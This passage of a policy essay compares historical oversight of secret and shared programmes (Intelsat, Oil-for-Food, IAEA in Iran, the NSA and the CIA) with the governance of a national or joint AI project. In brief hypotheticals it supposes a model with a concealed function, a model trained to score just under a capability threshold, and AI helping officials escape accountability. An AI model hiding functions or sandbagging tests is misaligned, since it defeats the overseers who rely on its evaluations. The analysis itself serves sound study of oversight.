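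In the 1980s deregulation opened the market to satellite companies that competed with Intelsat, as Pelton (2025), a former official of both Comsat and Intelsat, recounts. With the Cold War over and fibre-optic cables taking much of its business, Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Its history supports Stone's argument that attractive alternatives outside an organisation give a member power inside it. Europe gained influence as it became able to build its own satellites, and the United States lost interest in a shared monopoly once it could do without one.

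Citizens could follow much of this because Comsat had public shareholders and governments published both treaties. A secret AI project would probably have neither public shareholders nor published treaties.

### Oil for food, and kickbacks

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq. To relieve the hunger that followed, the Council later let Iraq sell oil and spend much of the money on food, medicine and other civilian goods. Buyers paid into a UN-controlled account. Oil exports under this Oil-for-Food Programme began in December 1996, and the programme lasted until 2003.

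A sanctions committee of all fifteen Security Council members supervised the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq. The committee worked by consensus, so any member could put a contract on hold. The United States placed most of the holds, and Britain many of the rest, usually because they feared that Iraq could put items such as pumps or chemicals to military use. By 2002 they were holding up more than $5 billion worth of goods. Critics complained that the holds harmed Iraqi civilians, but the two governments clearly took the danger of weapons seriously.

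Meanwhile Iraq was taking bribes on a huge scale. From 2000 it told many suppliers to raise their prices, typically by about 10%, and pay back the extra as a "service" fee. A supplier with $10 million of wheat would charge the UN account $11 million and return $1 million to Baghdad. The money came out of funds meant for Iraqi civilians. Iraq also made oil buyers pay secret surcharges on each barrel.

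An inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the American central bank, published the full figures in 2005.

| | Oil sales | Purchases of goods |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $64.2 billion | $34.5 billion |
| Companies involved | 248 | 3,614 |
| Companies whose contracts involved illicit payments | 139 | 2,253 |
| Illicit income for Iraq | $229 million | $1.55 billion |

More than half the companies on each side of the trade had contracts that involved illicit payments. Some may not have known about the payments, because agents often made them. Iraq earned far more from smuggling oil outside the programme than from these payments, about $11 billion between 1991 and 2003 by the inquiry's estimate.

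### Did rivals ignore what they could share?

Much of this case fits the earlier prediction that rivals restrain abuses that shift power between them but tolerate those they can all profit from. The committee checked contracts closely for weapons parts but barely examined prices. UN staff said they had warned it about suspicious prices in some 70 contracts, and it put none of them on hold for that reason. Companies from many member states were profiting, with Russian and French firms among the largest traders, while Iraqis, who had no seat on the committee, bore the losses.

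The United States was the government most determined to keep pumps out of Iraq, but it let its allies pay Iraq billions for smuggled oil. Much of the oil went to Jordan and Turkey, important allies that had lost a great deal of trade because of the sanctions. The United States knew about these sales and repeatedly waived its own laws so that it could keep giving both countries aid.

But the kickbacks gave Saddam Hussein cash that nobody else controlled, and he could have spent it on weapons. The United States and Britain should have wanted to stop that kind of shift in power. A less cynical explanation for why they didn't is that their experts were checking contracts for dangerous goods, so an overpriced wheat contract looked harmless to them.

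The two governments also acted against the oil surcharges once they understood them. Iraq had been proposing official prices a little below the market, which left buyers enough profit to pay a bribe. Russia, China and France were reluctant to tighten the rules, so from late 2001 the United States and Britain used their veto to block prices until after the oil had been loaded, when they could match them to the market. A trader who had been making 50 cents a barrel and paying 25 of them to Iraq would lose 20 cents a barrel if the new pricing cut his profit to 5 cents. The surcharges faded during 2002, but the method also discouraged buyers and cut the money available for food.

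A commercial rival raised one of the earliest alarms. In early 2000 Canada, which competes with Australia to sell wheat, told UN officials that Iraq was demanding improper payments and that an Australian exporter might be making them. The UN asked the Australian government, which accepted the exporter's denial, and the matter went no further. The exporter, AWB, turned out to have paid more than $220 million, more than any other supplier. Canada had a good motive for complaining and was right, but nobody was prepared to check its claim.

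The UN Secretariat did no better. Volcker's inquiry concluded that the programme's head, Benon Sevan, had asked Iraq for oil allocations on behalf of a trading company and had received nearly $150,000 in corrupt payments, which Sevan denied. It also found that his office had learned of the kickbacks and failed to report them properly to the Council, and it criticised Secretary-General Kofi Annan's management. Fifteen governments supervised these officials, but none caught Sevan, and each could assume that another was checking prices.

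Reporters had described the surcharges while the programme was running, but the wider scandal broke only in January 2004, after the invasion, when the Baghdad newspaper *Al-Mada* published a list from Iraqi government files of some 270 people and organisations said to have received oil allocations. Annan appointed Volcker that April. The inquiry couldn't compel witnesses or punish anyone, so penalties depended on individual countries. Australia, for example, held a public inquiry into AWB with powers to demand documents. Vertical accountability succeeded where the committee had failed, but only after the Iraqi government was overthrown and its files were opened.

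### Iran and a board that includes its attackers

The IAEA answers to a board of 35 governments, which can report a country to the Security Council. In the agency's dispute with Iran, the members watching most closely are also willing to use force.

On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran had broken its obligations to account for its nuclear material. Rost points out that the finding came years after the violations. Israel attacked Iran the day after the finding, and the United States soon joined, bombing the enrichment plants that inspectors had been visiting. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency.

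Some inspections resumed, but only at undamaged sites. In October 2025 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the UN General Assembly that they were going ahead but that there was "still some way to go" (Global Issues, *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global tests*, 2025). A new war began on 28 February 2026, and in June the board again demanded access but did not yet send the case to the Security Council (Ynetnews, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026). That month the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspectors to return (Deccan Chronicle, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Iran still kept inspectors out of the bombed plants.

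On 9 September the IAEA board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association judged in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) that the Council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto its resolutions. The two countries had joined Iran in stating that the referral had no legal basis and would politicise a technical matter.

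The same procedure had worked better in 2006, when the board reported Iran to the Council. The Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. Russia and China could have vetoed those measures, but at the time they also wanted to restrain Iran. The rules were the same in 2026, but relations between the great powers had changed.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way round the veto. The deal suspended UN sanctions, but any of the major participants could bring them back by complaining of a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted within thirty days to keep them suspended. A veto therefore could not stop the sanctions from returning. This resembles the suggestion that an AI model should go out of use unless the board renews its approval. Britain, France and Germany used the Iran procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September.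 But the procedure could not make unwilling governments enforce them. Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions, and Iran did not open the bombed sites.

### Why Iran says it can't let inspectors in

By the board's meeting on 19 November 2026, inspectors had not entered the bombed plants for seventeen months. In the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran had still not said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of stonewalling.

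Iran replied that anything inspectors learned would reach the United States, a member of the IAEA's board, and that nobody could guarantee Washington wouldn't use it to choose targets. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring meant blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. In 2025 Iranian officials had also accused the agency of passing confidential information to Israel, but outsiders could not confirm this.

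The argument is convenient for a government that may have something to hide. The four Western powers replied that, according to Grossi, no technical obstacle now kept inspectors out. But Iran's fear of a leak is reasonable even without proof of one. Board members are entitled to the agency's reports, one of them had already bombed the sites those reports described, and American spies had once worked inside the UN inspection teams in Iraq. A country in that position might refuse access even if it had hidden nothing.

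The board has therefore been good at noticing and reporting problems. Its members disagree about who is to blame, but hardly anyone disputes that inspectors can't get in, and the public can read about it within hours. The board has been less able to stop the problem, because inspectors need Iran's consent and the Security Council needs the consent of its five permanent members. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, but it also ended the monitoring that had shown where the uranium was.

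A joint AI body could run into the same trouble. Suppose country B's inspectors report on the power supply and security of a data centre in country A. If B then sabotaged the site, A would close it to everyone, including members that had no part in the attack. A ban on such attacks would help only if A believed B would obey it. Inspectors might also confirm which models were running without recording anything about the building, though nuclear inspectors can hardly verify a plant without knowing where it is.

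### What the four records have in common

| Body | Who watched | What they cared about | What they could see | What they could stop | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABACC | Each country's nuclear experts, with the IAEA | Diversion to weapons | Material and records; centrifuges stayed covered | Little directly; the other country could suspend the agreement | Annual reports |
| Intelsat | Partner governments and telephone companies | Contracts, technology and votes | Accounts, contracts and inventions | At first, some important decisions; later, anything the United States wanted alone | Published treaties |
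| Oil-for-Food | Fifteen Council members and UN staff | Goods with military uses | Contracts, but not the secret payments | Any contract | The press, then Volcker's inquiry |
| IAEA in Iran | Inspectors and 35 governments | A possible Iranian bomb | Much until June 2025, very little since | Nothing without Iran or the Security Council | Public votes and statements |

In all four cases, governments found the problems they were looking for much more reliably than other problems. ABACC's inspectors account for uranium by the kilogram. Intelsat's partners knew how much research Comsat was giving to outsiders. The sanctions committee examined pumps but missed kickbacks from more than two thousand companies. A joint AI body would need someone whose job was to look for abuses that no member government feared.

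None of the four bodies investigated its strongest member for a serious abuse. Intelsat's partners ended the American majority, but the United States consented and its military had its own satellites. Other Security Council members could not make Washington act against its allies' smuggling of Iraqi oil. The IAEA's board has no power over an American decision to bomb. The evidence on restraining staff is better, but mixed. Comsat lost its management contract by agreement, while Sevan stayed in his post until the programme ended.

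These cases don't give a reliable success rate for inspections between rivals, because governments choose when to create such bodies. Suppose a hundred pairs of rivals could set up mutual inspections. The inspections would work 90% of the time in the twenty pairs with better relations and 30% of the time in the other eighty. If only the friendlier twenty go ahead, the observed success rate will be 90%, although the rate across all hundred pairs would be 42%. ABACC seems to be one of the friendlier cases. Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspections after they had largely stopped fearing each other, so their experience is weak evidence of what would happen between the United States and China.

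Inspection can also look less effective than it is when inspectors are sent mainly to governments that are already distrusted. The Security Council sent inspectors to Iraq and supervised its trade because it already distrusted the Iraqi government. The Oil-for-Food Programme and the Iranian inspections may have done badly because their tasks were harder, and the results might have been worse without them.

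The most informative evidence comes from bodies that outlived the conditions they were created in. Iran joined the NPT in 1970 under the Shah, then a close American ally, and inspections continued for decades after the 1979 revolution until war cut most of them off. Intelsat's single system survived the first European competitors but not the loss of American support. ABACC has met only mild hostility so far. A joint AI body set up in calm times would face a similar change in conditions when one member pulled ahead. One set up in a panic after an AI disaster would face distrust from the start, so the Iraqi and Iranian cases are better guides to it than the Brazilian one.

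## The record of classified oversight within one country

The mixed record of rival governments is a reason to prefer a classified national project only if oversight within one country has worked better. The United States is the best test case because reporters, courts and Congress have documented so many of its secret programmes. It also has a strong legislature and a free press, so classified oversight has probably worked better there than in most countries.

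### Who may know, and what they may do

The Senate and House intelligence committees do most of the oversight of secret American programmes. Congress created them in 1976 and 1977, after investigators exposed assassination plots abroad and spying on Americans at home. The law requires the president to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" about intelligence work. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only eight people about a covert action: the party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior opposition member of each committee. The Pentagon can limit knowledge of its most sensitive programmes to a similarly small group from the committees that handle defence.

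Inspectors general work inside the agencies, where they can demand documents, question staff and hear whistleblowers. They report to both Congress and the head of their agency. The secretary of defense and the CIA director can halt an investigation by their own inspector general on national security grounds, but must tell Congress. President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general in one night in January 2025. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

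Legislators can ask questions, hold up appointments and withhold money, but these powers weaken when fewer legislators are briefed. The eight leaders usually can't bring expert staff or talk to colleagues afterwards. If the director of a secret AI project assured them that a model had no hidden functions, they couldn't ask an outside researcher whether the tests could find any. To cut the project's budget, they would need the votes of colleagues who didn't know what the money was for.

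Publishing classified information is harder still. The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the Vietnam War. But a member who did this today would probably lose access to secrets. Senate rules let the intelligence committee vote to publish classified information and let the full Senate overrule a president who objects, but the Senate has apparently never done so.

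### The Manhattan Project

The army spent about $2 billion building the atomic bomb, mostly under vague headings in its general budget. In February 1944, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told three leaders of the House what the money was for, and that June he told four senators. They agreed to get the funding through Congress without explaining it to anyone else. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, had asked in 1943 about a huge plant in Washington State, but dropped the question when Stimson said it was secret. He got a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945. By then, Soviet spies inside the project knew far more about it than almost anyone in Congress.

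The few legislators who knew about the Manhattan Project could have refused to fund it, but that would have delayed a weapon that might be decisive during a war. When Representative Albert Engel threatened to challenge the spending in 1945, the army took him and four colleagues on a tour of its plant at Oak Ridge, and he dropped the matter.

Experts inside the project had little more influence. In 1945 the government set up an Interim Committee to advise the president on nuclear energy, and a panel of four physicists to advise the committee. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a proposal for governing a secret American AI project, points out that the physicists were not full members and their recommendations weren't binding. Many other scientists on the project disagreed with the panel's support for using the bomb on Japan.

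The government revealed the project in August 1945, and a 1946 law moved control of nuclear weapons from the army to a civilian commission. One abuse stayed hidden much longer. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the project and then for its successor injected plutonium into eighteen hospital patients, without their informed consent, to learn how the body handles it. A House subcommittee described the experiments in 1986, but few people noticed. In 1993 Eileen Welsome of The Albuquerque Tribune identified some of the patients and told their stories. The government then opened its files, and President Clinton apologised in 1995.

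### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The 1946 law also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the strongest case for legislative control of a secret technology. Each chamber supplied nine members, no more than five of them from one party. The new Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee fully informed. The committee could hire its own experts, write legislation and, from the 1950s, approve much of the commission's spending before Congress appropriated the money. Members often served for many years and learned the subject well.

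In late 1960 some of the committee's members toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to stop an allied pilot from taking off with one. They reported this to President Kennedy early in 1961, and in June 1962 he ordered locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could use one without a code. With an expert's help, the committee had identified a danger that the armed services had tolerated and got it fixed without a leak. This is close to what supporters of a national AI project would want from a committee.

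But the committee's members wanted more bombs, more reactors and a nuclear navy, and they were slow to press the commission about harm to workers. Government doctors had warned since the 1950s that radioactive gas in uranium mines would cause lung cancer. The committee did little about it until The Washington Post put the story on its front page in March 1967. Hearings and a federal exposure limit followed in May.

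By the 1970s critics objected that the commission was promoting the same industry it regulated, and that the committee was protecting both the commission and the industry. Congress broke up the commission in 1975 and abolished the committee in 1977. Like the governments that supervised Iraq's oil sales, the committee had a blind spot, despite its expertise and power over money.

### The telephone records

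In October 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. At first the government told a few congressional leaders and the presiding judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, about the programme. From 2006 the court authorised the collection under a law that let investigators obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism inquiry.

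The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court did restrain the NSA's staff. After the government admitted errors in 2009, the court learned that the NSA had been checking new phone records every day against a list of 17,835 telephone numbers, only 1,935 of which met the court's standard of suspicion. For several months, the judge made the agency get permission for each search. But the court kept approving the collection, and until 2013 no lawyer argued before it that the whole programme was illegal.

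The intelligence committees knew about the programme too. Before Congress renewed the law in 2011, the Justice Department prepared a secret summary for all legislators, but the House committee did not tell House members they could read it. Senator Ron Wyden, who had read the secret interpretation of the law, could only warn that when Americans learned of it, "they will be stunned and they will be angry." At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." Wyden knew this was false but couldn't correct him in public.

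In June 2013 the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked a court order that required a Verizon company to hand over all its customers' call records. Within seven weeks the House came within twelve votes of defunding the NSA's bulk collection of call records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2014 that the programme lacked a sound legal basis and that it had found no case in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise bulk collection, and Congress passed a law that ended it in November of that year.

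A leak alone had not been enough. In May 2006, USA Today described a vast NSA database of call records, but telephone companies denied parts of the story, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm their role. Snowden's document was much harder to deny. It also gave the companies' customers evidence, which earlier plaintiffs had lacked, that the government held their records.

### The CIA's secret prisons

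From 2002 the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad and used waterboarding, prolonged sleep deprivation and other brutal methods on some of them. It briefed the senior members of the House and Senate intelligence committees in September 2002, after the waterboarding had begun, and some of them later disputed accounts of what they had been told. The full Senate committee learned of the interrogation methods only in September 2006, on the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the prisons.

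Those who knew could object privately. Representative Jane Harman wrote to the CIA in February 2003 advising it not to destroy its videotapes of interrogations, but the agency destroyed them in 2005. Its inspector general concluded in May 2004 that some interrogators had gone beyond what the Justice Department had approved, and questioned whether the approved methods were lawful. The CIA suspended the harshest methods but resumed them within a few months.

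Dana Priest of The Washington Post revealed the prisons in November 2005. The next month Congress banned cruel treatment of prisoners, a measure prompted by photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib, an American military prison in Iraq. After a Supreme Court decision on the rights of detainees in June 2006, Bush moved fourteen prisoners to Guantánamo Bay. President Obama closed the programme in January 2009.

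The Senate committee's own investigation came late, prompted by a New York Times report in December 2007 about the destroyed tapes, but it was thorough. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records. In the summary it published in December 2014, the committee counted 119 prisoners, at least 26 of them wrongly held, and concluded that the CIA had misled the White House, Congress and the public about how well the methods worked. The CIA admitted serious failings but maintained that the interrogations had produced useful intelligence, and most Republicans on the committee dissented. During the inquiry, CIA employees searched computers the agency had set aside for the committee's staff, and the CIA director apologised for the search. The full report, of about 6,700 pages, is still secret.

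### Who corrected what

| Case | Who knew in secret | What they could do | How the abuse came out | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Seven congressional leaders, from 1944 | Refuse money in wartime | Plutonium injections: a little-noticed House report in 1986, then a newspaper in 1993 | The experiments had stopped in 1947 |
| Atomic energy | Eighteen legislators with expert staff | Write laws and block spending | Danger to miners: a newspaper in 1967 | A federal exposure limit |
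| Telephone records | A few leaders; later two committees and a secret court | Set conditions, or hint in public | A leaked court order in 2013 | A law passed in 2015 |
| CIA prisons | Senior committee members; later full committees | Object in private | A newspaper in 2005 | A court ruling, a new law and a new president |

In all four cases the secret overseers either knew little or knew a good deal and kept quiet, and journalism prompted most of the correction. Critics of classified oversight can fairly cite this record, along with the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, which few senators read. But the four cases also show that voters, reporters and ordinary courts can check a secret programme without security clearances. They needed one insider willing to take a risk, a newspaper willing to print the story, and a legislature or court with the power to act on it.

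The overseers did best when someone departed from official policy. The surveillance court caught the NSA breaking its rules, and the CIA's inspector general caught interrogators going beyond what they were authorized to do. Neither stopped the policy itself, which came from the president and his lawyers. If a director gave the order to the six engineers, classified oversight would have some chance of stopping him if he acted on his own, but much less if he acted for the president.

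These cases can't show how often classified oversight fails, because an abuse that overseers stop in secret may stay secret. Suppose a government commits a hundred abuses. Cleared overseers stop fifty of them, and reporters expose ten of the rest. The public record then contains only the ten that reporters exposed, all of which the overseers missed. It leaves out the fifty that the overseers stopped and the forty that nobody discovered. The locks on nuclear weapons in Europe suggest that overseers have had some successes in secret.

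Exposing a secret program also takes luck. Snowden, like Priest's sources, happened to know something he could explain and newspapers could check. Only one or two people might know about a concealed function in an AI model, and a reporter would need access to the model to confirm it. An AI project could also replace many of the staff who might have leaked out of conscience, since a few engineers could already direct large teams of AI agents in November 2026.

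### Disclosure after the fact

Even if exposure usually comes late, expecting it might deter officials from abuses. In *Democracy Declassified* (2014), the political scientist Michael Colaresi argues that a democracy needs secrets to defend itself, but leaders can use secrecy to hide incompetence and corruption, and citizens who suspect this will be less willing to pay for or fight in their leaders' wars. He proposes letting leaders keep secrets for a time while making it likely that outsiders will examine those secrets later, through legislatures with investigative powers, freedom of information laws that cover national security, and a protected press. Expecting this scrutiny gives leaders a reason to behave and citizens a reason to trust them in the meantime.

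He compares democracies over several decades and finds that those with stronger institutions of this kind tend to have more public support for their security policies and do better in international disputes. This counts against the common belief that oversight weakens a country abroad. The evidence is a correlation, though, and well-run countries may be better at both oversight and foreign policy.

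The delay is important. Suppose an official gains 4 from an abuse and would lose 20 if it came out. The chance that it eventually comes out is 0.8, and he values a loss next year at 0.9 of the same loss today. If disclosure takes *T* years, the abuse doesn't pay as long as

0.8 × 20 × 0.9^*T* > 4

With a delay of five years, the expected loss is 9.4, which is enough to deter him. With a delay of twenty years, it is only 1.9. Beyond about thirteen years, the loss no longer deters him, and the NSA collected telephone records for almost twelve years before Snowden's leak. A president who will leave office in four years may care even less about the distant future.

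Colaresi assumes that the people who learn the secret can still punish the official who kept it. If there is a 50% chance that a powerful AI system has put the official beyond their reach by then, his expected loss halves, and disclosure deters him only if it comes within about six and a half years. A national AI project would therefore need much faster disclosure than the programmes in these four cases had.

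### The secret rules for testing AI

In 2026 the American government began to supervise frontier AI partly in secret, though it does not run a classified national project. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs officials to set up a classified test of how well AI models can attack and defend computers. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence, and it does not require anyone to report to Congress or publish the results.

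White House officials finished the AI framework by the deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). They then decided to show it only to participating companies, which left other firms, researchers and American allies to guess at its contents (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. They told Axios that the framework covers only closed models and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). Fortune (2026) noted that the list of trusted partners was also unknown.

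Publishing a test of hacking ability could show attackers which skills the government fears most and let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. These risks justify hiding the test questions, but they are a weaker reason for hiding the procedure, the legal authority or the names of the companies that get early access.

The framework may also be less voluntary than its name suggests. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on 1 July. Late in June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released the model widely only after approval. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to a licence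 that Congress never authorised. He imagines an abuse in which an administration secretly gives the latest models to its own party, but not the other, before an election. He accepts that a government may sometimes have good grounds to restrict a dangerous model.

In *The Many Open Questions*, a later analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An American ally would need to know the answer to the last question before entering a joint AI body. Just Security, another legal publication, argued that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that had no basis in statute. But a company would have to sue, and one that needs the government's goodwill for its next release may prefer to comply.

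The fight over the documents shows how vertical accountability works against a secret programme. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the group argued that the value of the records was "measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the review and Congress would soon have to vote on related legal protections.

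The suit quickly produced 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to the AI critic Gary Marcus in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request, but on 30 October the government declined to produce the key documents, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, including the seven-page framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government said the framework was classified, protected by other laws and part of internal deliberations. Judges usually defer to the executive on what national security requires, so the group may well lose.

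Congress has done little so far. Two Democratic senators wrote to officials asking how much the industry had influenced the framework, as Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Nobody has shown that officials have abused the framework. But abuse is harder to recognise when the citizens the framework is supposed to protect can't read its rules, even though the companies it covers can.

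### A board and auditors for a national project

Better institutions might make a national AI project easier to oversee than the programmes in these cases. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or forbid the project's most dangerous steps. Its members would have the same access to data centres, records and staff as contractors on site. Before the project began training a large model, used it internally or gave it new permissions, the technical teams would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the step was safe. They could proceed only if a supermajority of the board approved.

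One model for the AI board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Energy Department must give the safety board access and answer its recommendations but may reject them, whereas the AI board's decisions would be binding. If the AI board had five members, the same party limit, and a supermajority of four, the president's party could not approve a dangerous step alone.

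Under the proposal, any engineer could also halt a training run if she suspected an extreme and imminent danger, though a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. Staff with less urgent concerns could take them to a panel outside their chain of command, through a representative who kept their names secret. The law now protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove about a new technology. One option in the proposal is therefore to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

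A special inspector general with AI expertise could audit the safety work of a secret national AI project, as similar inspectors have audited the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue. A separate team would estimate the risk at each stage without helping to manage it. The Defense Department's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and the department must publish those reports within 60 days, except for material whose release would endanger national security.

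These measures would give the six engineers much better options than a wartime physicist or an NSA analyst had. One of them could stop the run and explain why to people who understood the evidence. That would probably end the matter if the director had acted alone, but the outcome would be much less certain if the president were behind him, because the president would choose the board's members and might dismiss the inspector. A model that worked exactly as the president wanted might also pass every safety test, since Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board as far as possible to technical safety and leaves strategic uses of AI to others. Hastings-Woodhouse treats the concentration of power as a serious problem outside the scope of the proposal.

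Congress could reduce this gap by requiring the board to disclose, for example, every halt and split vote, and the general reason for each, within two years. Technical details could stay secret for longer. With a two-year delay, the earlier calculation gives an official an expected loss of 6.5 against a gain of 4, even if he has a 50% chance of escaping punishment. The rule would work only if the board knew about the abuse and a president facing exposure did not first persuade Congress to repeal the rule.

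## Statistical studies of how governments judge and control one another

Researchers have also analysed thousands of decisions that governments have made about one another, and estimated the size of effects that the theories only predict. Much of this work measures how governments judge each other's conduct at home, which is quite different from supervising a body they run together. Studies of the UN Security Council, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) are more relevant, because governments share control of those organisations.

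### Who criticises whom

In the Universal Periodic Review, each UN member answers to the others for its human rights record every few years. A review typically lasts three and a half hours. The government under review may speak for 70 minutes, and the others share 140 minutes to recommend changes. The reviewed government then decides which recommendations to accept.

Terman and Voeten (2018), in *The Relational Politics of Shame*, analysed 41,066 of these recommendations, from the first reviews of 192 countries and the second reviews of 112. They graded each one from 1 (praise or a very small request) to 3 (a demand that the government change its behaviour). Governments accepted 96% of the mildest recommendations, 84% of those in the middle and 56% of the most severe. They measured how close two governments were politically by their votes in the UN General Assembly.

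Governments were gentler when they reviewed friendlier countries. When a reviewer was closer to the country under review by one standard deviation, a typical difference between pairs of countries, its recommendations were milder by an average of 0.13 points on a scale from 1 to 3. Military allies were milder by a further 0.04 points. Donors were also milder toward countries that received a large share of their aid. These results support the theory that rivals are harsher critics, but the 0.13-point difference is small.

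Some cases were far from the average. When Tunisia was reviewed in 2008, under a dictatorship that fell three years later, more than 50 of the 64 governments that spoke used their time to congratulate it. Japan, one of its donors, called it a model of democracy. Speaking time is limited, so a government under review has good reason to encourage its friends to sign up and fill it. A joint AI body could have the same problem if its director decided which members' experts got time to question the engineers.

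But Terman and Voeten counted 1,454 cases in which a government made a recommendation of the most severe kind to a military ally. They also found no sign that governments were more lenient in a year when they faced a review themselves. This is mildly reassuring about mutual inspection, although governments may return favours over a much longer period.

Terman and Byun (2021), in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, used data from the same reviews and found that governments tend to criticise adversaries on sensitive issues that threaten a regime's power and legitimacy, and to raise safer topics with friends. The difference in severity probably understates how much harder rivals are on one another, because a friend's firm demand about school attendance and a rival's firm demand about torture would both get a grade of 3.

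In the case of the six engineers, A's friends on the board might ask for better record-keeping, while B would be more likely to ask whether the model was sending papers to A's leader.

### Whose criticism governments accept

Governments were more willing to accept criticism from friendly governments. With the severity and broad subject of the recommendation held constant, they were 6 percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation from a reviewer one standard deviation closer to them. For the most severe recommendations, the difference was 8 points. Governments were also 5 or 6 points more likely to accept a recommendation from a government that sold them weapons.

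If governments accept 56% of severe demands from an average reviewer, they would accept about 64% from a friend one standard deviation closer and about 48% from a rival one standard deviation further away. The rival would have to make four such demands to get as many accepted as the friend would with three. This is a real disadvantage, but rivals can partly make up for it by making more demands.

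Terman and Voeten explain the difference by what the critic stands to lose. A friend who criticizes risks a valuable relationship, so the accused government takes the complaint seriously and wants to repair the damage. It can dismiss a rival's complaint as hostility, and accepting it might look like surrender. This fits Lupia and McCubbins's argument that people more readily believe an informed party that makes a visible sacrifice.

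Another possible explanation is that friendly governments mostly ask for things they know the other will accept. The study sorted recommendations into only eight broad subjects, and friends may choose the easier requests within each. Each pair of governments also appears only once or twice, so the study couldn't track what happened when their relations changed.

Accepting a recommendation is also only a promise to act on it. According to one count cited in the study, governments had at least partly carried out 48% of the recommendations they had accepted within two and a half years, compared with 19% of those they had not accepted. Some of that gap may exist because governments accept recommendations they already plan to carry out.

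*The Geopolitics of Shaming* (Terman, 2023) adds survey experiments and case studies to the cross-national data. Terman concludes that adversaries are quick to condemn abuses but often provoke a counterproductive reaction, while friends are the most effective critics but can be reluctant to impose meaningful penalties. According to a UChicago News summary of her argument, *Why shaming other countries often backfires*, governments therefore shame one another most where shaming is least likely to work, and they can make abuses worse.

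This is a serious difficulty for the case for rival oversight, but more so for some abuses than others. In a human rights review, the accused government decides whether to accept the criticism. The board of a joint AI body could dismiss its director even if he rejected B's complaint. But if a repair needed A's cooperation, B would be the wrong government to ask for it. A close ally of A might do better, if B could persuade one to speak.

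The reviews offer little evidence about who would discover the function, because their recommendations rarely expose new facts about abuses. The studies measure which governments are willing to speak and which are listened to.

### The price of a seat on the Security Council

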